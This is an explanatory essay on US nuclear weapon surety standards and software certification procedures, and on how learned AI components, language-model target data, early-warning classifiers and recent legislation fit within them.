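# Nuclear surety, certification and mission assurance when artificial intelligence is involved

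## What nuclear surety, certification and mission assurance require

Nuclear surety is the safety, security, reliability and control of nuclear weapons and the systems that carry them. A nuclear weapon system includes the weapon, the aircraft or missile that delivers it, and the equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. Governments certify all of these before they allow nuclear operations. Certifiers have to decide whether they can use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work and whether they can accept it as part of what they certify. Most of the public documents and most of the vocabulary are American.

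According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the aim is for a weapon always to detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never to detonate in any other environment or for any other reason.

### Always and never

The two demands conflict. In an invented example, a station checks incoming orders with a device that rejects 1 genuine order in 100 and accepts 1 false order in 100. If the designer adds a second, independent device of the same quality and requires both to accept an order, only 1 false order in 10,000 gets through, but the station rejects almost 2 genuine orders in 100, because either device can block one. If the station instead accepts any order that passes at least one device, it rejects only 1 genuine order in 10,000 but accepts almost 2 false ones in 100. No arrangement of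 these two devices improves on the single one in both respects; that would take better devices or more of them. A learned classifier has the same trade-off, set by the threshold above which it raises a flag.

Reliability engineers therefore look at what must work, while safety engineers look at how things fail. The Department of Defense requires reliability in normal environments, the conditions planners expect in storage, transport and wartime use. Safety must also hold in abnormal environments, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship. A weapon that has been through a fire need not work afterwards, but it must not detonate.

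Designers prefer passive protection, which works without having to do anything. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, puts removing a hazard first, followed by passive engineered measures, active engineered measures and, last, administrative controls. A learned component that had to compute something correctly to keep a weapon safe would be an active measure, so its sponsor would first have to explain why no passive measure would do.

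For the "always" requirement, the Department of Energy uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working when properly ordered. Its list of possible effects includes the mere perception that a critical component is not functioning. Someone could cause that effect without touching the weapon by corrupting a health-monitoring program so that it raised false alarms.

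### The four surety standards

For half a century and more the American rules have rested on four standards. The current text is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that replaced Directive 3150.02 of 2013. Each standard calls for "positive measures", meaning the procedures, safeguards and design features that together keep weapons safe, secure and under control. The measures must:

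1. prevent a nuclear yield from any weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, unless under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent the same four steps from happening inadvertently, in all normal and all credible abnormal environments;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authority.

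The wording of the fourth standard is new. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the standard required only adequate security of nuclear weapons. Deborah Rosenblum, the official quoted in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department attributed the revision to its growing reliance on digital technology. It defines digital means broadly, as logical access to hardware, firmware, software and anything else that generates, processes, protects, stores or communicates data, so the term plainly covers an AI model.

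It is less clear whether the new wording is binding yet. Under the Department of Defense instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department has published implementing rules and the services have revised their own. The department's list of current manuals, *DoD Issuances*, still included the 2014 manual in October 2025. In January 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implemented both the new instruction and the old manual. Anyone judging an AI proposal would do well to check it against both versions of the standards.

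The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that the word implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. For its own operations, the Department of Energy requires a positive measure to interrupt each credible chain of events that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive, and a second, independent measure to interrupt it if the first fails. If the second measure is missing and planners achieve adequate safety by other means, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security must approve the operation. Independence is hard to establish for learned software. Two neural networks trained on the same data can fail on the same input, so it would be difficult to argue that they count as two independent measures.

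### The numerical criteria

A few published probabilities accompany these qualitative standards. Engineers often call them the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, the official who set out the original figures in a 1968 letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. The first three rows below appear in both the Department of Energy order and the Department of Defense manual, and the last two appear only in the manual.

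| Event | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Premature nuclear detonation in normal environments, before launch or before the enabling signals arrive | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| The same in abnormal environments | 1 in a million per accident or exposure |
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT equivalent when the high explosive detonates from any single point (one-point safety) | 1 in a million |
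| Premature nuclear detonation of a warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Premature nuclear detonation of a bomb after the pre-arm signal, endangering the delivery aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |

The unit of each limit matters as much as the number. One in a billion per weapon lifetime comes to about four in a million over the combined lifetimes of a stockpile of 4,000 weapons. The one-in-a-million limit for abnormal environments applies to each accident separately. The after-launch limits are far looser, and the Department of Defense describes the one for warheads as a general minimum that a particular weapon may need to exceed.

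The one-in-a-billion figure in the Department of Defense manual covers only malfunctions of the weapon's own components, so it is not a target for every AI component in a nuclear system. The calculation assumes that no input signals reach the weapon except specified ones, for instance for monitoring. It therefore excludes the case where a computer elsewhere in the system wrongly sends a signal. Certification covers that case with a qualitative requirement that the equipment around a weapon must not expose it to abnormal environments, send it unintended signals, or help anyone send unauthorised ones. The criteria thus set no specific failure rate for a learned component outside the weapon. They do show the order of magnitude at which the designers work, which testing alone cannot practicably demonstrate.

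### Surety, certification and mission assurance

The terms surety, certification and mission assurance overlap in ordinary use, but a truck that moves weapons between a storage site and an airfield can illustrate the differences. Surety is a property of the weapon system, and the truck would weaken it if anything about the truck could harm the weapon or loosen control over it, such as failing brakes, an engine fire or a cab that a stranger could enter. Certification is the responsible authority's official finding, after examining this model of truck, its software and its crew, that they are fit for use with nuclear weapons. Mission assurance is the work of keeping essential military functions running through failure, accident and attack, which here means making sure the weapons would still arrive if the depot flooded or half the fleet broke down.

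A system can meet the requirements for one of nuclear surety, certification and mission assurance and fail another. For example, a truck may be safe without being certified, and a certified fleet may be too small for its mission. An AI tool that predicts breakdowns or reroutes messages may greatly improve mission assurance without providing any evidence about surety, but people tend to confuse the two in AI proposals by treating the improvement as such evidence. Mission assurance also covers much more than the weapons, including power supplies, spare parts and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry their orders.

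Official definitions of surety differ slightly. The Department of Energy defines it as safety, security and use control. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, its standard practice for checking that the parts of a nuclear weapon system are compatible, adds reliability. The wider definition is more useful here because it covers the requirement that weapons always work when their use is authorized, as well as the requirement that they never detonate by accident or without authorization.

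Nuclear certification has two parts. Design certification is a finding that procedures, software, equipment and facilities are sufficient for their nuclear functions. Operational certification is a finding that people and units are capable of their missions. Neither is permanent. Under the Department of Defense manual, any modification that could degrade nuclear surety requires a new certification before operational use. This rule is directly relevant to software that its makers expect to retrain.

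### Who certifies what

The US Departments of Energy and Defense share the judgement. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, is responsible for designing and producing the weapons. A joint group reviews each finished design against its requirements. The Department of Energy then records the safety certification in its final development report, and the Department of Defense accepts the weapon as certified.

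The military department that operates the weapon is responsible for everything around it. Support equipment and software go through much the same sequence everywhere. A programme manager designs and tests the item and assembles the evidence, independent technical reviewers examine it and make a recommendation, and the military department certifies the item or sends the package back.

Two organisations do most of the nuclear certification work in the Air Force. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, the Air Force Safety Center identifies the nuclear safety requirements that a design must meet. For software, it also decides which criteria apply and approves the organisation that does the independent checking, under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center manages the certification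 programme, and under MIL-STD-1822A its commander makes the final finding. That standard is some years old, and the Department of the Air Force has since reissued the instruction behind it. The Navy has the same duty for its Trident submarines, whose missiles its Strategic Systems Programs office manages. Much less of the Navy's procedure is public.

The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the software, such as keys, codes and algorithms, that it produces for its own equipment. The Department of the Air Force does not repeat that certification if the software runs under the conditions in which the NSA qualified it, and it treats the Department of Energy's software in the same way. Those conditions include the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. Developers routinely move neural networks between processors, which can slightly change the arithmetic. If the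 same conditions applied to neural networks, an earlier approval would not cover a network after such a move.

Each weapon system has safety rules that sit above the individual certificates. A Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group studies the system and may recommend rules, which the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) gives the NNSA a voting member in the group and requires the NNSA to state whether it concurs with the proposed rules. (The Department of War is the newer name for the Department of Defense.) Disputes that the two departments cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which they run jointly.

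Britain and France publish much less than the United States. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees the safety of the weapons programme, while the civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where the warheads are made. French law establishes "government control" over the deterrent, which covers both the integrity of the means and whether their use conforms to the President's orders. A separate defence nuclear safety authority deals with accidents and radiation. Neither country has published an equivalent of the detailed American software rules, so an outsider cannot say how either would treat a machine-learned component.

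### What is different about learned components

A programmer writes ordinary software as rules, such as opening a valve when the temperature exceeds a limit. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The developer chooses a mathematical structure, usually a neural network, that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds in examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands or millions of times. The finished model is essentially a file of weights and a short program that runs them. An engineer cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer by reading the weights. The Department of the Air Force already counts data files, configuration files and external parameters as software when they affect what a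 weapon system does, so a developer could hardly argue that weights are exempt from the rules because they are data.

Two kinds of model matter most in this field. A large language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise a test report, draft a safety requirement or write computer code, but it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. For example, if a simulation of a blast wave striking a shelter takes ten hours, engineers can run it for a few hundred combinations of distance, pressure and wall thickness and train a network on the results. The network can then estimate the result for a new combination in a fraction of a second.

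That estimate is trustworthy only near the cases the engineers ran. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, the shelter may have a kind of door that none of the simulations included, or a sensor may age and start to read high. The model will usually return an answer anyway, often without any sign of a problem. In many commercial uses, the result is a small loss of accuracy. In nuclear surety, distribution shift is a central problem because the first and third standards apply to accidents and credible abnormal environments, where a learned component has had the least real data to learn from.

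### A tool for certifiers, or a part of what they certify

How much this matters depends on where the model is used. Certifiers may use AI as a tool, for example to search old test records for a forgotten failure, to check that every requirement has a matching test, or to run a surrogate model over thousands of blast conditions. An error can then reach the weapon system only through a human decision, and there is time to catch it. Somebody can read the record, repeat the test, or run the slower full simulation for the most important cases. The danger is that nobody makes these checks and a certificate is based on a wrong answer.

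A learned component inside the certified system acts while the system operates, perhaps within seconds, on inputs that its designers never saw, and any evidence about it has to be gathered before it enters service. The most evidence is needed for a component that handles or affects a critical signal, which is an action or message that helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or return it to a safe state. Such software may have to undergo a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the Air Force's strictest software check, which also looks for sabotage.

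The same model could serve in either role, so whether the rules apply depends on how it is used, even if the product is labeled a "tool". The Department of the Air Force applies its nuclear software criteria to test software that validates the interface between an aircraft or missile and its warhead or bomb, and to software that interfaces with software already covered. A program that reads archived test results on an office computer is probably outside those criteria, but the same program is covered if it runs in the test set on the flight line and its output decides whether a component goes into the weapon system.

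## How nuclear weapon software is certified today

A U.S. Air Force programme office, the team that buys and maintains a weapon system, must complete a fixed sequence of documents and checks before it puts changed software into a nuclear system. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last changed in March 2026, sets out this sequence. The technical criteria are in the department's software safety manual, manual 91-119, which was issued in March 2020 and amended in August 2022.

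In a hypothetical example, the programme office for a nuclear-capable bomber wants to replace the software that calculates the aircraft's position, because crews complain that the position jumps about after long flights over water. The software merges readings from an inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's accelerations, with fixes from a radar that recognises the ground below. The office does not plan to alter anything that controls a weapon.

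### Declaring the change

The office starts with a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes what the new software does and gives the programme manager's view of what it might affect, including the safety criteria, the fit between aircraft and weapon, the published safety rules and crew training. The statement is due at least 45 days before the office invites bids for the work. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center then circulates it to the offices responsible for each kind of approval, including the Air Force Safety Center and the command that flies the bomber. If they find no effect on certification, the Nuclear Weapons Center confirms this in a letter and the process ends.

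All later steps depend on somebody recognising at this early point that a navigation change might affect a weapon. A programme manager who is short of time has some incentive to overlook this. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires the statement to include an analysis of critical signals whenever the new component lies on the path of such a signal or connects to a component that does.

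If the change needs approval, the Nuclear Weapons Center writes a basic Certification Requirements Plan, which lists the tasks and the documents it expects. The programme manager expands this into a full plan of how and when the programme office will do each task. Certification work begins only after the responsible offices sign the full plan and the Nuclear Weapons Center approves it. Each revision needs new signatures. A plan can cover compatibility with the weapon, nuclear safety design, the weapon system's safety rules, its technical instructions, and the readiness of crews and units. The software checks are part of nuclear safety design certification, which the Safety Center grants.

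### Following the critical signals

The Department of the Air Force's critical signals include those for authorisation, pre-arming, arming, and weapon launch or release. Each must begin with human intent, meaning an action by an authorised person. The analysis traces the signal from that action to the function it activates. For every component along the path, the programme office records how the component could affect the signal and what protects the signal from it.

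The command that makes a weapon safe is also a critical signal, but the weapon system may send it without human action because the Department treats human intent as implicit in a return to safety. The other requirements are similarly asymmetric. Two distinct human actions must precede a launch or release, while one is enough to withdraw consent beforehand. The Department regards it as a reliability problem if the software loses a pilot's consent on its way to the weapon, but as a safety problem if it loses the withdrawal of that consent.

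Many components on the path cannot cause harm. Under the manual, a component affects a critical signal only if it is designed to interpret the signal or could alter it in a way that wrongly activates a function or blocks a return to safety. The second condition does not apply when the receiver can itself verify the signal's source and integrity. A component that converts an encrypted message from one digital format to another therefore has no safety effect, even though the message passes through it.

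The Department also counts navigation validation as a critical signal, the confirmation of the target's location that the system needs before it enables the weapon's fuzing. The bomber's merging program never handles a command to the weapon, but it contributes to that confirmation by supplying the aircraft's position. Updating it as part of navigation maintenance therefore changes nuclear critical software, the manual's term for software that can affect critical signals or block a return to safety.

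Aircraft mission planning software, by contrast, needs no nuclear safety design certification. The rationale is that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data. The exemption does not depend on how the software works, so it also seems to cover software with a learned component.

### From requirements to tests

An independent verification organisation derives high-level goals, called Nuclear Safety Objectives, from the plan, then breaks them down into Nuclear Safety Requirements, each narrow enough to test. For the merging program, one objective might be that the system never validates a target location with corrupted position data. A requirement under it might be that, after a restart, the program marks its position as invalid until it has fresh readings from both sources. To test this, an engineer could restart the program partway through a simulated flight and see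 how it marks the position.

The organisation also has to show that every requirement in the plan leads to an objective and that every objective traces back to a requirement in the plan. This reveals any requirements that are not being tested and any tests that have no basis in the plan. The Safety Center approves the verification plan before the tests begin.

The Safety Center decides how closely each piece of software must be checked, based on what the software can do. The Department of the Air Force calls for an NSCCA, its strictest check, on software that starts, affects or validates a critical signal. It also calls for one on software that shares memory with such a program, since a fault in one could corrupt the other, and on software that protects weapons from intruders or abnormal environments without human involvement. If a person takes part in that protection, the software needs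 only a lighter check, called the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). The NSATE also applies to software that carries target data, to most sources of navigation data, and to equipment that tests critical components before installation. Regression testing, which repeats selected tests after an update, applies to software that does not normally affect critical signals but might do so through an unforeseen interaction.

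| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software meets its nuclear safety requirements and does nothing else that could violate safety | Show that the software meets its nuclear safety requirements | Show that an update has not disturbed critical signals |
| Who checks | An organisation independent of the developer | An organisation independent of the developer | The developer, or a body the programme office names |
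| Requirements and procedures | The checkers write their own, aimed at sabotage and unintended actions | The checkers may use the developer's | The developer's own tests |
| Tools | The checkers obtain or build them separately | The checkers obtain or build them separately | Shared with the developer |
| Search for sabotage | Yes, and the checkers guard their own work against it | No | No |

In the bomber, the inertial system and the radar may not need even an NSATE. They are independent and use different physical effects, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The program that merges their outputs would most likely need an NSCCA, because a fault there would corrupt the only position the rest of the system receives. When a programme office modifies software that requires an NSCCA, the checkers must analyse every component that interfaces with it, even if the change is small.

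The Department accepts inspection and analysis as evidence for most requirements, but it considers tests that run the software more likely to expose odd behaviour, particularly in complex systems.

### Independence, and the rebuilt program

The Department of the Air Force requires managerial, financial and technical independence from the developer for both the NSCCA and the NSATE, but does not define these terms. Engineers ordinarily take managerial independence to mean that the developer's managers cannot decide what the checkers examine or when they stop. Financial independence means that those managers cannot cut the checkers' budget when the results are unwelcome. Technical independence means that the checkers bring their own people, methods and tools. Even a team with its own managers and money is likely to miss whatever the developer missed if it relies entirely on the developer's test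 program.

The manual's more concrete rules are easier to enforce. The developer and the checkers cannot belong to the same company. If both are in government, they cannot share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. Anyone who leaves the checking team cannot join the developer's team on the same programme for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer. The checkers sign non-disclosure agreements and keep their methods to themselves. Defect reports should not let the developer work out which test found the defect, since a developer who knew the tests could, intentionally or not, write software that passes them and fails elsewhere. These rules also mean that the developer learns less from each failure and the two organisations duplicate some work.

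Checkers read source code, but the aircraft runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. A clean review of the source proves little if somebody altered those instructions afterwards or compiled them from a different version. The checkers should therefore finish by recompiling the source they reviewed, using tools they obtained themselves, and comparing the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered. This comparison would reveal a single changed bit in a two-megabyte program.

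A perfect match shows that the delivered program came from the reviewed source, but not that the source is correct, which the rest of the check examines. Nor can a match expose a fault in the compiler, because both builds would contain the same fault. To guard against deliberate tampering with compilers, the Department wants developers to acquire them in ways that hide their nuclear purpose from the supplier. The method also requires a build that comes out identical every time, which takes some care with ordinary code.

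### The decision

The verification organisation sends its report directly to the Safety Center. The report lists each test, who ran it and the result, and explains how the team kept its data from the developer. The team must also show that it tested under realistic operating conditions and ran the final checks on hardware equivalent to the production version, or on a simulation demonstrably equivalent to that hardware. Any finding that looks like intentional sabotage also goes directly to the Safety Center.

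The programme office assembles its own case for compliance, the Nuclear Surety Evaluation, which includes the critical signal analysis, a summary of the verification results and a list of any departures from the criteria. Software with known departures can still be certified, but for each one the Department of the Air Force expects an assessment of the likelihood and severity of harm, the programme manager's decision on how to reduce the risk, and formal written acceptance of the risk by an official with the authority to accept it.

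The Safety Center bases its decision on compliance with the design criteria and on "a suitable exercise of the design", meaning that the item has undergone the evaluation set out in the plan. Developers largely propose the numerical limits. For example, Manual 91-119 tells them to define maximum acceptable rates for recoverable faults that affect critical signals, but gives no figure. The Safety Center considers only complete releases, so an office cannot submit software with a known safety problem and promise to fix it in the next version.

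If the Safety Center is satisfied, it issues a Nuclear Safety Design Certification letter. When the other design tasks in the plan are complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a Design Certification Summary. Crews cannot use the software in nuclear operations until the operating command has certified a first unit and the Nuclear Weapons Center has issued a Nuclear Certification Summary. The Master Nuclear Certification List, an online database, marks each item "Design" or "Nuclear" accordingly, and only items marked "Nuclear" may be used in those operations. Units with a nuclear mission review changes to the list at least once a month, because the Nuclear Weapons Center can restrict an item at any time.

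### Networked systems and frequent updates

The sequence suits software that changes rarely and connects to few other systems. In late 2016, the Air Force was preparing to replace much of its nuclear force. Werner Dahm, chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, asked how far the current models for certifying nuclear systems would apply to modern networked ones, and how the board might rethink certification for them (Government Executive, 2016).

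The board studied the question in 2017 in *Nuclear Surety and Certification for Emerging Systems*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported several recommendations, at least one of which concerned the Nuclear Weapons Center, the Safety Center and the programme office. The magazine added that the Air Force had last certified such a system, the B-2 bomber, in the early 1990s, before the modern internet existed. Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, the deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration, said the service had drawn up a plan and that the time to worry about certification was 2018, not 2020.

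An early start helps reduce delay, but it doesn't help with software that keeps changing after it is certified. The Department of the Air Force addressed that problem in August 2022, in a new attachment to manual 91-119 on continuous delivery, the practice of sending small updates into service as soon as they pass automated tests. The Department prohibits continuous delivery for any software that needs an NSCCA or an NSATE, because updates would reach crews without review by the independent checkers.

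Other software in the same aircraft may be updated frequently if the designers keep it separate from the nuclear critical software. The nuclear critical software must have its own processor or a protected area of memory. It may send status data out, but it may not accept data or commands from the frequently updated software, which must also be unable to decrypt critical signals. Once the Safety Center and the independent checkers agree that the design meets these conditions, the programme office can issue regular updates without certifying each one, if automated regression tests run on every release. The Safety Center can still order a new NSCCA or NSATE if it thinks that many small changes have together become significant.

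The Air Force has therefore kept its old model for its most important software and allowed flexibility for the rest. The bomber's merging program could not use that flexibility because it supplies data to nuclear critical software, so every new version would go through the certification sequence again.

### What the Inspector General found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) reviewed the certification of the F-15E, B-2 and F-35A to carry the B61-12, the latest version of a gravity bomb that entered the American stockpile in 1968. All three aircraft had received design certification between April and September 2022. The evaluation found that the Air Force had complied with the requirements and completed every design certification task in each aircraft's plan. When the evaluation ended, only the F-15E also had operational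 certification.

The inspectors found that officials at the F-35 Joint Program Office had struggled to work out what the rules on independent verification required of the checking team, the programme office and the prime contractor. After some correspondence, the head of the Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division accepted the verification and issued the F-35A's safety letter. The inspectors warned that unclear guidance could lead to incomplete verification or even an incorrect certification in future.

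They recommended that manual 91-119 define the three kinds of independence and explain how to choose a checking team, how to ensure its independence, and how checkers may use the prime contractor's laboratory, equipment and software. The Air Force's Chief of Safety and the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center agreed, and promised the changes by April 2025. The August 2022 amendment, made about seven weeks before the F-35A's design certification, was already meant to clarify independence, so by 2024 both officials evidently accepted that it had not clarified it enough.

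The inspectors' favourable finding on whether the Air Force followed its requirements is good evidence about the procedure but only indirect evidence about the software. The F-35A episode is perhaps more instructive, because it depended on one official's reading of an unclear text. The question about the contractor's equipment would be even more difficult for a learned component, because its developer may have the only training data and the only computers that could repeat the training.

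### The edition in force

The Air Force Safety Center has begun to rewrite manual 91-119. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* that the center brought together more than 80 specialists from the service, industry and other parts of government for three days. Segura does not date the meeting but expected the new edition later the same year. The organisers wanted to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements while giving programmes more flexibility in how they develop software. Segura does not mention machine learning.

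In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the March 2020 edition of the manual, with its August 2022 amendment. That text does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, and it still does not define the three kinds of independence. References in other documents are not a reliable way to identify the current edition. When the Department of the Air Force amended its certification instruction in March 2026, it left the manual's 2012 edition in the reference list. A new edition may have appeared since July, so anyone preparing a submission should check the site. Under the 2020 text, a programme office that proposes a learned component has to argue from criteria written for conventional code.

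## Deciding how much scrutiny an AI use needs

A programme office that wants to use AI has to establish early whether manual 91-119, the Air Force's software safety manual, applies. That depends mostly on where the AI's output goes. But some AI uses could contribute to a nuclear disaster without involving anything the manual covers, so a reviewer also has to ask what harm an error could do.

### A sorting procedure

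The procedure below is unofficial. Its second step follows the manual, and the later steps cover what the manual leaves out.

1. Follow the output. List each person and machine that receives it, then whoever or whatever acts on it next, until the chain ends in an action on a weapon or a decision by a person. A sponsor may describe only the first recipient.
2. Ask whether the software can affect a critical signal. Software that carries target data, supplies navigation data or tests critical components also belongs in this group. If the answer is yes, the manual sets the minimum and the Air Force Safety Center decides which check applies.
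3. Describe the worst credible result of a wrong output, assuming that the recipient believes it. Consider missed problems as well as false alarms. If one model serves a whole fleet, assume that the same error appears everywhere at once.
4. Ask who would notice the error, using what other information, and in how much time.
5. Set the level of scrutiny by whichever is more demanding, the manual or the possible harm. Good answers in step 4 can reduce the scrutiny that step 3 suggests, but they cannot reduce what the manual requires.

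The table applies these steps to six uses.

| Use | Worst credible result of a wrong output | What manual 91-119 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Searching maintenance records | A worn part stays in service, or crews withdraw sound parts across a fleet | Nothing, unless the software also tests components or connects to software that the manual covers |
| Controlling a facility system | Damage to a weapon, or exposure to an abnormal environment | Compliance with the safety criteria if the software was custom-built for an essential system, with three exclusions |
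| Aircraft mission planning | A properly authorised weapon goes to the wrong place | No design certification |
| Combining navigation sources | The system confirms a target's location from a false position | Most likely an NSCCA |
| Classifying early-warning data | Leaders believe in an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one | Probably nothing |
| Decision support for a commander | The commander chooses from a false or incomplete picture | Probably nothing, until the output enters the weapon system as target data |

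The records tool usually needs the least scrutiny, because an engineer can read the original record and test the part. A missed fault is harder to catch than a false alarm, since nobody looks for a record that the search did not return. The requirements change if the same model is used in test equipment. The Department of the Air Force calls for an NSATE on test software that could wrongly pass a damaged component meant to make the weapon safe. Later changes to constants that only set test limits do not call for another NSATE. Adjusting a model's alarm threshold might count as such a change, but retraining the model probably would not, because it alters the reading as well as the limit.

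For facility systems, the manual covers software written specifically to control equipment the Air Force counts as essential. A programme office can exclude software built into a commercial component if the office uses the component as intended, every identical component runs the same software, and nobody can modify the software without the manufacturer's authorisation. It can also exclude software if the Safety Center judges that other design features would prevent a software failure from affecting safety. The control software for a hoist might qualify if a mechanical brake holds the load whatever the controller does.

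The remaining exclusion is for licensed software that has been on the market for at least five years, "possibly as different versions or releases". That wording suits ordinary software, where most of the code stays the same between versions. A new version of an AI product may contain an entirely retrained model, so five years on the market would be little evidence of how the current version behaves. The programme office should still explain in its Nuclear Surety Evaluation why the software is suitable, and a reviewer of an AI product should read that explanation closely.

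A learned program that merges navigation sources would most likely need an NSCCA for the same reason as the bomber's conventional program. But the Department of the Air Force does not require even an NSATE for a component whose position data can only block a launch or release and plays no part in confirming the target's location. An error in such a component could still stop an authorised weapon from working, which matters for the "always" requirement, so step 3 may require more evidence than the manual does.

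### How AI advice becomes target data

The exemption for aircraft mission planning software depends on an operator entering the target data into the system. The Department of the Air Force requires the system to protect the data as a critical signal once it is entered, but the same coordinates may have been in an uncertified program a few minutes earlier.

Suppose a language model compiles target data from several reports and gives a latitude as 41.32 degrees instead of 41.23, an error of about 10 kilometres. The operator enters the figure as shown. The aircraft's software must detect improper entries and notify the operator, but 41.32 is a valid latitude. Every certified component then works correctly, and the weapon goes to a place the President did not approve.

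There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because planners may need to change their software often, release still requires two distinct human actions, and other reviews of the plan may catch the mistake. The case is strongest when the operator has worked out the data or at least understands where it came from. It is weaker when the operator copies a long list that a model produced, because the operator can enter the numbers without checking them.

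The exemption does not prevent a programme office from asking for more scrutiny. For example, the office could have a person or a separate conventional program work out the target data again from the original sources before anyone enters it. The exemption mentions only aircraft, so the office should not apply it to missile planning.

### How AI can shape human intent

Early warning and decision support come further back in the chain. Under Department of the Air Force rules, a critical signal's path begins only when an authorised person acts, so it does not include what that person saw or read beforehand.

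A classifier that labels radar or satellite data as a missile attack sends nothing to a weapon, so the manual probably does not apply to it, although other rules on testing and security may. If the classifier is wrong and the President orders a response, the order is still valid. The crews perform the required actions, and the certified equipment works as designed. The resulting launch does not violate the second surety standard, which allows a deliberate launch at the direction of competent authority.

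Even a highly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a classifier examines 1,000 harmless events a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack, which produces a false alarm about every 2.7 years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000 and the classifier never misses one, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 alarms will be real. A leader who knows only the one-in-a-million error rate could easily conclude that almost every alarm is real.

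The manual treats independent navigation sources more lightly, which suggests a partial remedy. Leaders would be better protected if they also saw data from a different kind of sensor that the classifier had not processed. The second reading adds much less if the classifier filters both sensors.

Decision support is harder to assess because there may be no single output to check. A tool might summarise intelligence, list options or estimate an opponent's reaction, and a commander is less likely to notice a missing option than a false statement. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. A tool could therefore be acceptable for slow planning but not in a crisis. A reviewer should assume the shorter time unless something prevents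 people from using the tool in a crisis.

Tracing where an AI system's output goes is difficult in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. The developer of an image classifier for ordinary intelligence work may not know that the classifier's results contribute to a nuclear assessment.

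### What law and policy require

Congress addressed AI in nuclear systems in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the policy statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement covers the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

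ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the section as enacted under the heading "Sense of Congress", a label Congress uses for statements of opinion. The policy statement uses "should" and does not define a positive human action. It also concerns the execution of a presidential decision, which comes after the President has formed a view. If a false warning led to a properly executed order, it would be hard to show that anyone had departed from the policy.

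*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act for fiscal 2026. According to Lawfare, Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI development and formulate policies for reducing its risks. The committee could eventually write rules that affect nuclear systems, but creating it does not by itself give certifiers any rules to apply.

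The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the act for fiscal 2027 went further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For other lethal force, the wording in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is looser, and bans AI only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The nuclear ban would settle the simplest case, in which software orders a launch, but it might not settle a case in which software recommends a launch and a person agrees within seconds.

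The committee's draft also does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban on 2 June in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). That ban would directly affect mission planning.

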